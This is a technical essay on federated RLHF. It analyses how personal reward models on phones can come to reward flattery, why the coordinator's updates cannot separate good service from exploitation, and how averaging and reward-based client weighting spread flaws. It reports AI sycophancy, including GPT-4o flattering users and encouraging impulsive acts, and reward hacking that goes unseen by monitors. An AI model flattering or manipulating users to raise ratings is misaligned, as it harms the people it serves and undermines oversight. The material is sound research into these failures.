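The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the model's memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI believes that all these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

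Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on live users, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' positive response.

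The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, staff monitoring early usage and user feedback could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, because the company changed several things at once.

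Both companies' experience shows how user feedback can fail as a reward, but it is not evidence that federation hides the failure, because both trained their models centrally. OpenAI's staff could use the same model as everyone else and notice that something was wrong.

### A small group on private phones

If a policy treats only a few users badly, the average rating barely changes and may even rise. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and raise their average rating from 4 to 9 out of 10 when the assistant starts encouraging their worst ideas, while everyone else stays at 7. The overall average rises from 6.94 to 7.04. A central operator with access to the conversations could still find the problem by reading some of them. If every conversation with a gameable user were harmful, a random sample of 100 conversations would have about an 87% chance of including at least one. In federated RLHF,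 the coordinator cannot draw that sample because the conversations stay on users' phones.

Finding the worst cases among real users may take far more than 100 conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The researchers used an automated system designed to protect privacy, but it still needed the transcripts.

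Williams and colleagues found that a language model could recognise the overt harm in therapy and political conversations but often missed the subtler steering in the other two settings. They stress that the language model has to check replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, because other prompts may not trigger the behaviour. A coordinator that runs the averaged model on its own prompts could therefore see only good advice.

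When each phone trains its own policy, the policy also no longer has to tell users apart. The central chatbot had to find a cue, such as a favourite colour, before it could treat gameable users differently. A policy trained on a gameable user's phone gets ratings only from that user, which is closer to the experiments in which every user was gameable. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with user-specific adapters (small sets of extra weights trained for one person), but they did not test them.

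Scarce ratings reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues had thousands of starting situations for each type of conversation, and their simulated users rated every reply. A phone owner who leaves seven hearts a year gives the policy very little to learn from, whether good or bad. The risk is greater if she rates replies often, or if the phone uses a more plentiful signal, such as continued conversation.

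FGRPO weights clients by their reported improvement, so if the ratings served as the reward, a phone whose ratings had risen from 4 to 9 would get extra influence over the shared model.

### When fresh feedback corrects the error

The main argument for using the owner's reactions directly is that the owner responds to what the policy currently produces. A frozen reward model, which training no longer updates, keeps its errors, such as a bias towards length. An owner who finds a 400-word reply too long can give it a thumbs-down, and the next update will make such replies less likely.

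The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, offers some support from live tests. Reinforcement learning on users' own behaviour raised watch time by 0.610% and the number of videos viewed by 0.647%, compared with 0.537% and 0.505% for learning from a reward model. But these figures measure engagement, so we can't tell from them whether viewers were glad to have spent the extra time.

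Fresh feedback corrects an error only if the user notices it and the system logs her reaction. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations from which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. This is partly because these cases were often identified by the user's expression of regret. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so it may not reflect the user's view of any particular reply.

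Fresh feedback can correct padding, because padding annoys the phone's owner as she reads. If the assistant falsely claims to have booked a hotel, she finds out when she arrives, and by then her thumbs-up may already be in the log. If it convinces her that her sister is entirely to blame, she may never see anything to correct. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users rated new replies in every iteration, and the harmful behaviour still grew because the ratings rewarded it.

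A learned reward model can sometimes be less biased than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to invite the problematic behaviour to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from up to 32 candidates did not change that behaviour much. This reward model drew on ratings from more than one person, unlike a model fitted only to the owner's ratings.

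Collecting fresh feedback is also slow. FedRLHF calls for new feedback at each of its τ local steps, but a phone that trains overnight can't get any while its owner is asleep. If τ is 10 and she rates one batch of replies a day, a single round takes ten days. The phone could finish sooner by reusing yesterday's ratings, but after the first step those ratings are for replies from an older version of the policy. It could also fit a reward model to her past ratings to score new replies, but this would bring back the errors of a frozen reward model.

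## Why the policy update does not separate better service from exploitation

The coordinator cannot read the conversations on a phone, but it receives the phone's policy update unless secure aggregation is in use. A policy that has learned to flatter has different weights from one that has not, but this difference is not enough to identify the phones that serve their owners badly. The update reflects what the proxy rewarded, and the same proxy can suit one owner and harm another.

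### The update reveals the proxy

For a single prompt x, the optimal policy under the KL penalty described earlier is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is optimal, rewrite the training objective as

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*. Statisticians call this exponential tilting: the new policy keeps the old probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. Taking logarithms gives the score back:

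r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives DPO from this equation. A coordinator could also use it to infer a client's proxy score from an update. Suppose the reference policy is the model the coordinator sent out. The coordinator can rebuild the client's policy from the update and compute how likely each policy is to write any reply. The logarithm of the ratio of the client policy's probability to the reference policy's, times β, is the proxy score plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant affects neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. If the client does not disclose β, the coordinator learns only r/β. It could not tell scores of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1 from scores of 0, 10 and 20 with β = 10.

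Something close to this recovery works in practice. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed proxy rewards from a language model's replies before and after RLHF, without using the original reward model or any training records. For each prompt, they took one reply from the trained policy and four from the original, and trained a network to pick out the trained policy's reply. If the tilting formula holds, the score that does this best is the proxy reward, up to the same constant and scale. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with five known reward models, the rank correlation between reconstructed and actual scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When they trained the original model on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 chose the resulting replies over those of the first trained policy 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

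The method needs a lot of text, and its accuracy improved noticeably between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs of replies. That requirement would not stop a coordinator that had rebuilt a client's policy, since it could generate as many replies as it needed.

### Two owners, one update

Anna's and Beth's phones have the same prompts and the same local reward model. Both women ask the assistant whether their business plans are any good. Anna is asking for fun and enjoys the flattery even when it is wrong. Beth is about to borrow money. The assistant has three possible replies, and β is 1.

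| Reply | Probability before | Proxy reward | Probability after | Log of the ratio | True value to Anna | True value to Beth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and correct | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Long and correct | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Long and flattering but wrong | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 2 | −2 |

The log ratios go up in steps of exactly 1, as the proxy rewards do, so the coordinator can recover the proxy. The two phones send the same update, although training raises the mean true value for Anna from 0.70 to about 1.35 and lowers it for Beth from −0.10 to about −0.77.

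Real training involves chance, so two phones would not send identical files even with identical inputs. To allow for this, let u be an owner's true preference, r the proxy, X the prompts and s the random choices in training. The phone computes its update Δ from the weights it received and from r, X and s. True preference affects r, but it has no other route into the calculation. Therefore

P(Δ | r, X, u) = P(Δ | r, X)

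Anna's and Beth's updates have the same probability distribution, so any test the coordinator runs on them will flag Anna's phone as often as Beth's. A test that catches 90% of phones like Beth's will also falsely flag 90% of phones like Anna's.

The argument does not depend on the tilting formula, which just makes the example easy to calculate. Local training usually takes a few steps and stops well short of the optimal policy, so the scores that the coordinator recovers are a distorted version of the proxy. But the partly trained policy still depends only on the received weights, r, X and s. With DPO, the recorded comparisons replace r and the argument is otherwise unchanged.

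*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that if two reward functions lead to the same intermediate object, everything computed from that object is the same for both. In federated RLHF, the intermediate object is the proxy, the reward model fitted on the phone. The policy, the update and any sum of updates are all computed from the proxy, so no analysis of them can recover a distinction that was lost when the proxy was fitted.

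### More reports of the same kind

Giving the coordinator more information may not help, because much of what a phone could easily add to its report also comes from the proxy. Anna's and Beth's phones would both report that the mean reward had risen from 0.70 to 1.35. FGRPO, which weights clients by their reported improvement, would give both phones the same extra weight.

The tilting formula shows why a rising reward is weak evidence of better service. As 1/β increases, which weakens the penalty, the optimal policy's mean proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy scores among the replies it currently writes. Because a variance cannot be negative, weakening the penalty never lowers the reported reward. The mean true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true value, which can be positive or negative. At the start of training, this covariance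 is 0.61 for Anna and −0.43 for Beth. The coordinator would need to know it, but nobody can compute it without some measurement of true value.

The size of the update is no better as a warning sign. Both trained policies are 0.32 nats from the reference policy, a small fraction of the 3.9 nats that the loosest data-based budget allows for 50 comparisons. When β is large, the divergence is approximately the variance of the proxy scores divided by 2β², so it measures how sharply the proxy distinguishes between the assistant's ordinary replies. A phone that has correctly learned a demanding owner's tastes also sends a large update, and a size limit would restrict that phone as much as Beth's.

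Uploading the whole reward model would not distinguish better service from exploitation either, because Anna's and Beth's reward models are the same. Beigi and colleagues had a complete reconstructed reward, but they still needed outside information to find its faults, namely a set of replies already known to exploit it. They estimate that about 100 to 500 such replies are enough. They used the set to identify features that contributed unusually to the scores of exploitative replies. A score built from those features ranked a random exploitative reply above a random ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the proxy reward alone. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know what the exploitation looks like before collecting such a set, so the method is less useful for kinds that nobody has anticipated.

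### How good a proxy would have to be

The coordinator would not need to distinguish better service from exploitation if it knew that every phone's proxy reward was safe to optimize. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, a policy change that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

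This standard is extremely demanding. Suppose an owner's true values for the three replies are 0, 1 and 2, and her phone's proxy gives them 0, 1.5 and 2. The proxy ranks every reply correctly. A policy that always writes the middle reply has a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true value of 1. A policy that writes the best reply 60% of the time and the worst reply 40% of the time has a proxy reward and a true value of 1.2. A phone that switched from the second policy to the first would raise its proxy reward but serve its owner slightly worse.

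Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when the policy can vary freely. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the policy's probabilities. If two such sums do not rank all policies in the same order, some small shift of probability will raise one and lower the other. The only exceptions are rewards that give every policy the same value. Considering only policies with nearly the highest possible proxy reward does not help, because small shifts in every direction are still possible. The theorem does not strictly cover neural networks, because a fixed number of weights cannot produce every possible policy. Still, it gives little reason to expect a reward model fitted to 50 comparisons to be safe by chance.

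If the set of policies were finite, as it would be if the phone could choose only among five ready-made styles of reply, then for any true preference there would be some proxy that is informative and unhackable but not equivalent to that preference. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and the phone might not learn it.

A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is giving a low score to an excellent policy that training would be unlikely to find. It also ignores how much true value is at stake, so the small loss in the example counts as much as Beth's bad loan.

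Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to how people choose proxies in practice. Under their definition, the proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before RLHF. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy then produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of their examples, self-driving cars in a traffic simulator learn to raise the average speed, which goes with shorter journeys among human drivers. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse, Howe and colleagues.

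By this standard, Beth's proxy in the table was bad from the start. Its correlation with her true preference under the original policy is −0.53, and this poor fit is the source of her loss. The case is more worrying if the original assistant hardly ever writes the flattering reply. Suppose the three starting probabilities are 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The correlation for Beth is then +0.50, and someone checking the assistant's ordinary replies would find the reward model moderately good. The next table shows the effect of optimizing it. Anna's true values equal the proxy rewards, so her column also shows the reward that both phones would report.

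| Penalty strength β | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Mean true value for Anna | Mean true value for Beth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.17 nats | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 nats | 3.0 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 nats | 26 | 1.73 | −1.22 |

Beth's mean true value peaks at about 0.42 when β is close to 1.2. At β = 1, her phone has already overoptimized slightly, but the policy is still better for her than the original, so it is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. At β = 0.5, it is. Anna's phone sends the same update as Beth's at each value of β, but its policy serves Anna better each time β is lowered.

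The χ² divergence in the table is another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1 over the new policy's replies, so it grows very quickly when the policy favours replies that used to be rare. Laidlaw and colleagues use it to prove a lower limit on the true improvement. If ρ is the correlation under the base policy, and each gain is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy, then

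true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

For Beth at β = 1, the limit guarantees an improvement of at least 0.06, and the actual improvement is 0.07. At β = 0.5, the right-hand side is negative, so the limit guarantees no improvement. For Anna, ρ is 1, so the χ² term vanishes and the guaranteed gain equals the proxy gain however far the policy moves. A coordinator with the update could estimate the proxy gain and the χ² divergence on its own prompts, but both are the same for Anna and Beth. The formula distinguishes them only through ρ, which the coordinator does not have.

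The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues run into the same obstacle. In their RLHF test, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 when they optimized the proxy without a penalty. With the best KL penalty, it was 16.81, and with the best χ² penalty, 16.94. But they identified the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a phone cannot measure. They also left out a comparison policy trained directly on the large model because they found that with enough optimization a policy could exploit that model too.

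### What can break the tie

Given the proxy, the prompts and the training procedure, the policy update contains no further information about what the owner truly prefers. The update still carries some information about her, because her true preference influenced her choices and those choices shaped the proxy. Fifty choices, each between two drafts, carry at most 50 bits of information about her tastes, and some of this remains in the weights.

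How the coordinator should interpret that information depends on assumptions it cannot get from the update. Suppose half of all owners are like Anna and half are like Beth, and that the choices of 80% of the Annas and 10% of the Beths produce the proxy in the example. A coordinator that recovers this proxy should lower its estimate of the chance that the owner is a Beth from 50% to 11%. It would then conclude that the owner is probably an Anna, which is wrong for every Beth who sends this update. If flattery took in Beths so often that 80% of them produced this proxy, the chance would stay at 50%.

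Few people want wrong answers about their business plans, as Anna does, and a coordinator may reasonably assume so. If only 1% of owners are like Anna, there is a 93% chance that the same update came from an owner like Beth, even with the original 80% and 10%. Such assumptions work for factual errors if the coordinator tries the rebuilt policy on suitable prompts and notices the errors. They help much less with length, warmth or bluntness, where an owner could sincerely want either extreme.

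The updates also become distinguishable if true preference affects them by some route other than the proxy. A phone that stopped training whenever its owner complained would send smaller updates when it was serving the owner badly, so the size of an update would be evidence of the quality of service. Prompts could be another route. If Beth keeps typing "shorter, please", her phone will train on different prompts from Anna's, and their updates may diverge over several rounds.

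More comparisons would help if the mistakes in them were independent, as Aouad and colleagues assume in their theory of noisy preferences. In their construction, an owner compares every pair in a set of replies once, and the reply with the most wins gets closer in value to the true best as the set grows. With that much data, Anna and Beth would have different proxies and send different updates. But if Beth makes the same mistake every time because she cannot see that the flattering reply is wrong, more comparisons will not cancel it out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that produce the same preferences.

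Perfectly consistent choices reveal how an owner ranks replies, but not how much better she finds one than another. If she always picks the better of two replies, she makes the same choices whether she values three replies at 0, 1 and 2 or at 0, 1.5 and 2. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contains a related proof that in some tasks, under a standard model of how people compare sequences of actions, even error-free comparisons never provide enough information to recover the best policies.

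The most direct way to tell the two cases apart is to collect judgements of the new policy that were not used to train it. Suppose each phone shows its owner one reply from the old policy and one from the new, and the owner chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with the true values in the first table. Anna would pick the new reply about 63% of the time and Beth about 39%. If the phones sent the results to the coordinator, about 45 comparisons would be enough to distinguish Anna from Beth with a 5% chance of error in each direction. This is almost as many as the 50 comparisons on which the phone in the running example trained its reward model. The new comparisons would reveal the fault if Beth had never compared a flattering reply before and the reward model had guessed wrongly. But if the reward model learned the fault from Beth's own choices because flattery misleads her, she would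 probably choose the flattering reply again.

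## What averaging does to local exploits, in one round and over many

The coordinator averages the updates from many phones, so a flaw in only one reward model may almost vanish from the shared model, but averaging does not weaken a flaw that all the reward models have. Over many rounds, even a rare flaw can become strong again, depending on how the protocol limits divergence.

### Averaging policies pools their rewards

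Suppose each client k trains until it reaches the optimal policy for its own proxy reward r_k, and all clients use the same reference policy and the same β. By the tilting formula, client k's policy is then proportional to π_ref · exp(r_k/β). The coordinator could combine these policies by averaging the log-probabilities they give to each reply, using client weights w_k that add up to 1, and rescaling the result into probabilities. The combined policy is

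∏ π_k(y|x)^(w_k) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(Σ w_k r_k(x, y) / β)

This is the optimal policy for the weighted average of the clients' proxy rewards. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) and *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derive this result as a way to combine several rewards without retraining a model for each combination.

In an earlier example, a reward model added half a point for length alone. With β = 0.1, this raised the odds of a long reply by a factor of about 148. If one phone in 100 has this flaw, the average bonus is 0.005 points and the factor is only 1.05. If all 100 have it, the average bonus is still half a point and the factor 148.

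Averaging also shrinks real preferences. If one owner in 100 likes long replies, averaging shrinks her preference as much as it would shrink an error.

For small updates, averaging network weights, as FedAvg does, has nearly the same effect as averaging log-probabilities. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Small weight changes shift the logits almost proportionally, so averaging the weight changes nearly averages the logits. The error grows with the square of the differences between the updates.

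Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, both starting at 1. One phone raises the first weight to 1.1 and another raises the second to 1.1, so each phone's network outputs 1.1. The averaged network outputs 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025, which is only 0.0025 too high. If each phone had instead raised its weight to 3, each network would output 3, but the averaged network would output 2 × 2 = 4, which is 1 too high. Making the updates 20 times larger makes the error 400 times larger.

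Products like this occur in practice. In Chen and colleagues' FGRPO, clients train low-rank adapters, which express the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two small matrices. The server then averages the small matrices.

*EMAgnet* (2026) cites work in which averaging diverse fine-tuned policies, a technique called "model soups", improved performance. *Agentic-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, argues that averaging is fragile for networks trained independently, and safer for networks that share a starting point and stay close to it. FedAvg clients start each round from the same weights, but how close they stay depends on the number of local steps and the strength of the KL penalty. The pooling formula is therefore least reliable for phones that have optimized hardest.

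### Shared and client-specific flaws

Let e_k be the error in client k's proxy reward, meaning the proxy reward minus the true preference. It has two parts:

e_k(x, y) = s(x, y) + c_k(x, y)

The shared flaw s is the same on every client, and c_k is specific to client k. Suppose the client-specific parts are independent of one another and of s. If s has variance σ_s² across the replies that the reference policy writes, and each c_k has variance σ_c², the equally weighted average of N clients' errors has variance

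σ_s² + σ_c²/N

With σ_s² = 0.2 and σ_c² = 0.8, the variance is 1.0 for one client, 0.28 for the average of ten and 0.208 for the average of 100. Adding more clients could remove at most another 0.008. The shared flaw accounts for 20% of the variance with one client and 96% with 100.

These variances inflate scores. If the errors and the true preferences are independent and normally distributed, optimizing the averaged reward raises the mean error by the error variance divided by β. At β = 1, one phone training alone would overstate its improvement by 1.0 point, and the average of 100 phones would overstate it by 0.208 points. The shared flaw contributes 0.2 points in both cases.

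Some flaws are shared by some phones but not all. Suppose the 100 phones were divided equally among five languages, and 0.3 of the 0.8 client-specific variance were common to phones in the same language. The variance of the average would then be 0.2 + 0.3/5 + 0.5/100 = 0.265. A coordinator that ignored language would calculate 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208.

The split between shared and client-specific error can also change during training. Some errors, like the length bonus that continued to 400 words, grow as the policy's replies become less like the reward models' training data. If the reward models all extrapolate in the same way on those replies, a check on ordinary replies will underestimate the shared part.

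### Why reward models on different phones share flaws

Phones in one federation would probably build their reward models from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

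The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of around one percentage point or less, but they diverged on replies that optimization had selected. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 replies, they chose different replies more than half the time. Reward models scored a reply higher when they shared a pretraining run with the model that picked it, so some of the error came from the shared pretraining.

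Eisenstein and colleagues next combined five reward models into an ensemble, using the mean or median of their scores. In one summarization test, replies picked by an ensemble from five different pretraining runs beat the original policy's replies 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. Phones that start from one base model are more like the ensemble with a shared pretraining run, but they have the advantage of learning from different comparisons, supplied by each owner, while the ensemble's members all learned from the same ones.

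Even the more diverse ensembles left some flaws in place:

- A dialogue policy trained against the ensemble wrote lists in about half its answers. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, and people had preferred those answers no more often than others.
- Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The longest sequence of characters they had in common with the source text also doubled.
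- A policy trained to write factually consistent summaries made them shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong way on outputs far from the training data. The models' bias toward lists is the most worrying case for a federation, because nothing in the preference data indicated that people preferred lists. Reward models on a hundred phones could all acquire the same bias, and their agreement would look like a popular preference.

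These experiments did not cover other shared flaws, which could come from the interface and from people's common tendencies. Meta's users tended to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, so any phone that learned from hearts could learn to reward goodbyes. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people on average rated the endorsing chatbot higher, which suggests that many phones would learn to reward agreement. The split of 0.2 and 0.8 is only an illustration, since measuring it would require knowing the owners' true preferences.

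Averaging the weights of several reward models takes less compute than running them as an ensemble. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), this kind of averaging makes reward models more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes WARM (weight averaged reward models), whose developers reported better results than with ensembles. A related method, WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies), averages policies and also moves a trained policy partway back towards its starting weights.

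Wolf and colleagues' own results were less favourable. They ran RLHF four times in a row. Each time, they had the current policy generate new replies to 1,000 instructions, labelled the replies with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and trained a new proxy. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or the weights of all the proxies so far did about as well as using the latest one alone. These proxies were trained on quite different replies, as reward models on different phones would be. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores helped much more.

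Training one proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best at the smaller size. Federated RLHF avoids pooling comparisons, so averaging models may be a poor substitute for pooling when the reward models are small. But the experiment pooled data over time, not across people, so the loss from not pooling could differ for phones.

### When reward determines a client's weight

Equal weights dilute a client-specific flaw as much as possible. With unequal weights, the variance of the averaged error becomes σ_s² + σ_c² · Σ w_k², which increases as the weights become more concentrated. FGRPO concentrates weight on clients whose reported reward is rising.

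The server computes each client's relative gain h by dividing the client's improvement over its baseline by an estimate of how much its reward usually fluctuates. The client's weight is proportional to exp(h/τ), where τ is a temperature. A low temperature exaggerates differences between clients.

Suppose four clients each have a relative gain of 0.5 and a fifth has 2.0. The table shows the resulting weights, and the variance of the averaged error when the shared variance is 0.2 and the client-specific variance is 0.8.

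| Temperature | Weight of the client with gain 2.0 | Weight of each other client | Variance of averaged error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 20% | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 17% | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 15% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 53% | 12% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 4% | 0.76 |

In Chen and colleagues' five-client runs, the temperature started at 2.5 and declined towards 1.5, so the fifth client's weight in this example would be between 31% and 40%. If that client got its weight by exploiting a flaw, the last column understates the problem, because it is calculated as if the weights were unrelated to the errors. The error that raised the client's reward would also have raised its weight.

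Dividing by past fluctuation favours clients whose reward rises steadily. In the reported settings, the fluctuation estimate can range from 0.05 to 0.2. If the estimate adjusts slowly, a rise of 0.1 in mean reward gives a client with a steady reward history a gain of nearly 2, but one with an erratic history only about 0.5. A policy that steadily learns to pad its replies could therefore be mistaken for an unusually reliable learner.

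Those limits suit rewards between 0 and 1. A learned reward model's scores are not confined to that range, so a client's mean score could rise by a whole point in one round. Its gain would then be at least 5, because the fluctuation estimate cannot exceed 0.2. Against four clients with gains of 0.5, that client would have a weight of at least 83% even at a temperature of 1.5. The coordinator would have to rescale or cap the reported rewards to prevent this.

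The extra weight fades quickly because the baseline moves 80% of the way to the latest reward each round. If a client's reward jumps and then stays level, its rise above the baseline shrinks to a fifth of the original in the next round and a twenty-fifth in the one after. By then its update is already in the shared model, and the other clients will remove its effects only if their own rewards penalize those effects.

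FGRPO's server also rescales the weighted average before adding it to the model. For each network weight, it keeps running averages of the update and of the squared update, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If a network weight receives the same small average update every round, this ratio approaches 1 or −1, unless the update is so small that it is comparable to a tiny constant in the formula. A change that one phone in 100 sends every round could therefore end up nearly as large as a change that all 100 send, provided the other 99 send no change to that network weight.

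Chen and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated weights have a drawback. Their theory includes an error that further training cannot remove. The upper bound on this error contains the factor exp(2h_max/τ_min), where h_max is the largest possible gain and τ_min is the lowest temperature. With a maximum gain of 2 and a temperature of 1.5, the factor is about 14. The theory covers progress on the clients' own rewards, so it does not include the harm from optimizing a faulty reward.

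*Fed-GRPO* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) weights each client by the standard deviation of its rewards. For a pass-or-fail reward with a success rate of p on a given prompt, this is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the replies succeed and about 0.1 when 99% do. A client whose reward has saturated, such as one whose policy already gets the top score for every flattering reply, would therefore add little to the average.

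The weight is highest midway through learning, though. Suppose the proxy rewards only flattery, and the share of flattering replies grows from 2% to 50% and then to 98%. The standard deviation goes from 0.14 to 0.5 and back to 0.14, so the phone has most influence while the exploit is spreading fastest. Doubling all of a reward model's scores also doubles their standard deviation. With 50 comparisons and hundreds of features, a reward model can usually fit every comparison. Without some restraint, training will then keep enlarging the scores to make the model's predictions more confident, so the phones with the least data could end up with the largest weights.

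Fed-GRPO also sends clients the average reward across the federation. Each client then trains harder on prompts where its own reward is below that average and less on prompts where it is above. If the proxy is faulty, the low-scoring prompts may be the ones where the policy has not yet learned the exploit. For example, if the model on a phone already earns high reward by flattering its owner about her business plans, it would train harder on her questions about trains, where it has not yet learned to flatter her.

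*FedMOA* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses another signal, the weight each client's reward places on accuracy. The reward combines accuracy with other objectives, such as correct formatting. During training, the client gives more weight to objectives whose gradients keep pointing the same way and less to those whose gradients oscillate. The method treats a low accuracy weight as a sign that accuracy has nearly converged, and gives clients with a low accuracy weight more influence among those working on the same kind of task. The server never receives the rewards themselves.

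A client's influence is proportional to the exponential of 1 divided by its accuracy weight. If four clients have an accuracy weight of 0.5 and a fifth has 0.25, the fifth gets about 65% of the total influence. But a client's objective weights must add up to 1, so its accuracy weight also falls when another objective gains weight. A client making steady progress on length or formatting could therefore gain influence without becoming more accurate.

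The rewards in all three papers are ones that a program can check:

| Method | Signal that increases a client's influence | Rewards tested |
|---|---|---|
| FGRPO | Reward rising above the client's own baseline | Whether the answer matches a reference answer |
| Fed-GRPO | High standard deviation of rewards | Correctness in mathematics and coding |
| FedMOA | Low weight on accuracy | Correctness, with format, tag count, length or repetition |

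When the reward is for correct answers, a rising score nearly always means a better policy, and all three methods improved on plain averaging. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with FGRPO answered 41.9% of one set of reasoning problems correctly, compared with 38.8% for the best alternative method. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, weighting by standard deviation alone raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 37.1% to 38.0%. FedMOA's weighting alone raised accuracy on one benchmark from 62.6% to 64.0%. None of these experiments used a reward model of one person's tastes, so the idea that such weights would amplify an exploit is an inference from the formulas.

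FedMOA's experiments come closest to showing an easy reward displacing a more important one. Scores for format and tag count rose almost immediately, while accuracy improved slowly and unevenly. Wang and colleagues report that plain averaging often ended with high scores on the easy objectives and comparatively low accuracy. This was not overoptimization, because accuracy was still higher than it could have been without training on it.

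### How divergence builds up over rounds

In federated RLHF, the reference policy for the KL penalty can be either the original model in every round or the latest shared model. The latest shared model is convenient because the phone has just downloaded it and needs a copy anyway to compute its update.

If the latest model is the reference, every round tilts the result of the round before. Suppose the clients' reward models stay fixed, each client reaches its optimal policy, and averaging works as the pooling formula describes. With r̄ for the averaged reward, the shared policy after T rounds is

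π_T ∝ π_0 · exp(T · r̄ / β)

After T rounds, the policy is the same as a single round would produce with a penalty of β/T. Twenty rounds at β = 1 allow as much movement as one round at β = 0.05. If every phone has the half-point length bonus, the odds of a long reply rise by a factor of 1.6 in one round and about 22,000 in 20 rounds.

Client-specific flaws build up too, but averaging slows the process. If one phone in 100 has the length bonus and the others are neutral about length, the factor is 1.005 after one round. After 100 rounds it is 1.6, which that phone's own policy reaches in a single round.

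How far the shared policy moves in total depends on whether successive rounds push in the same direction. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the standard approximation for a small change δ in the network weights:

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ

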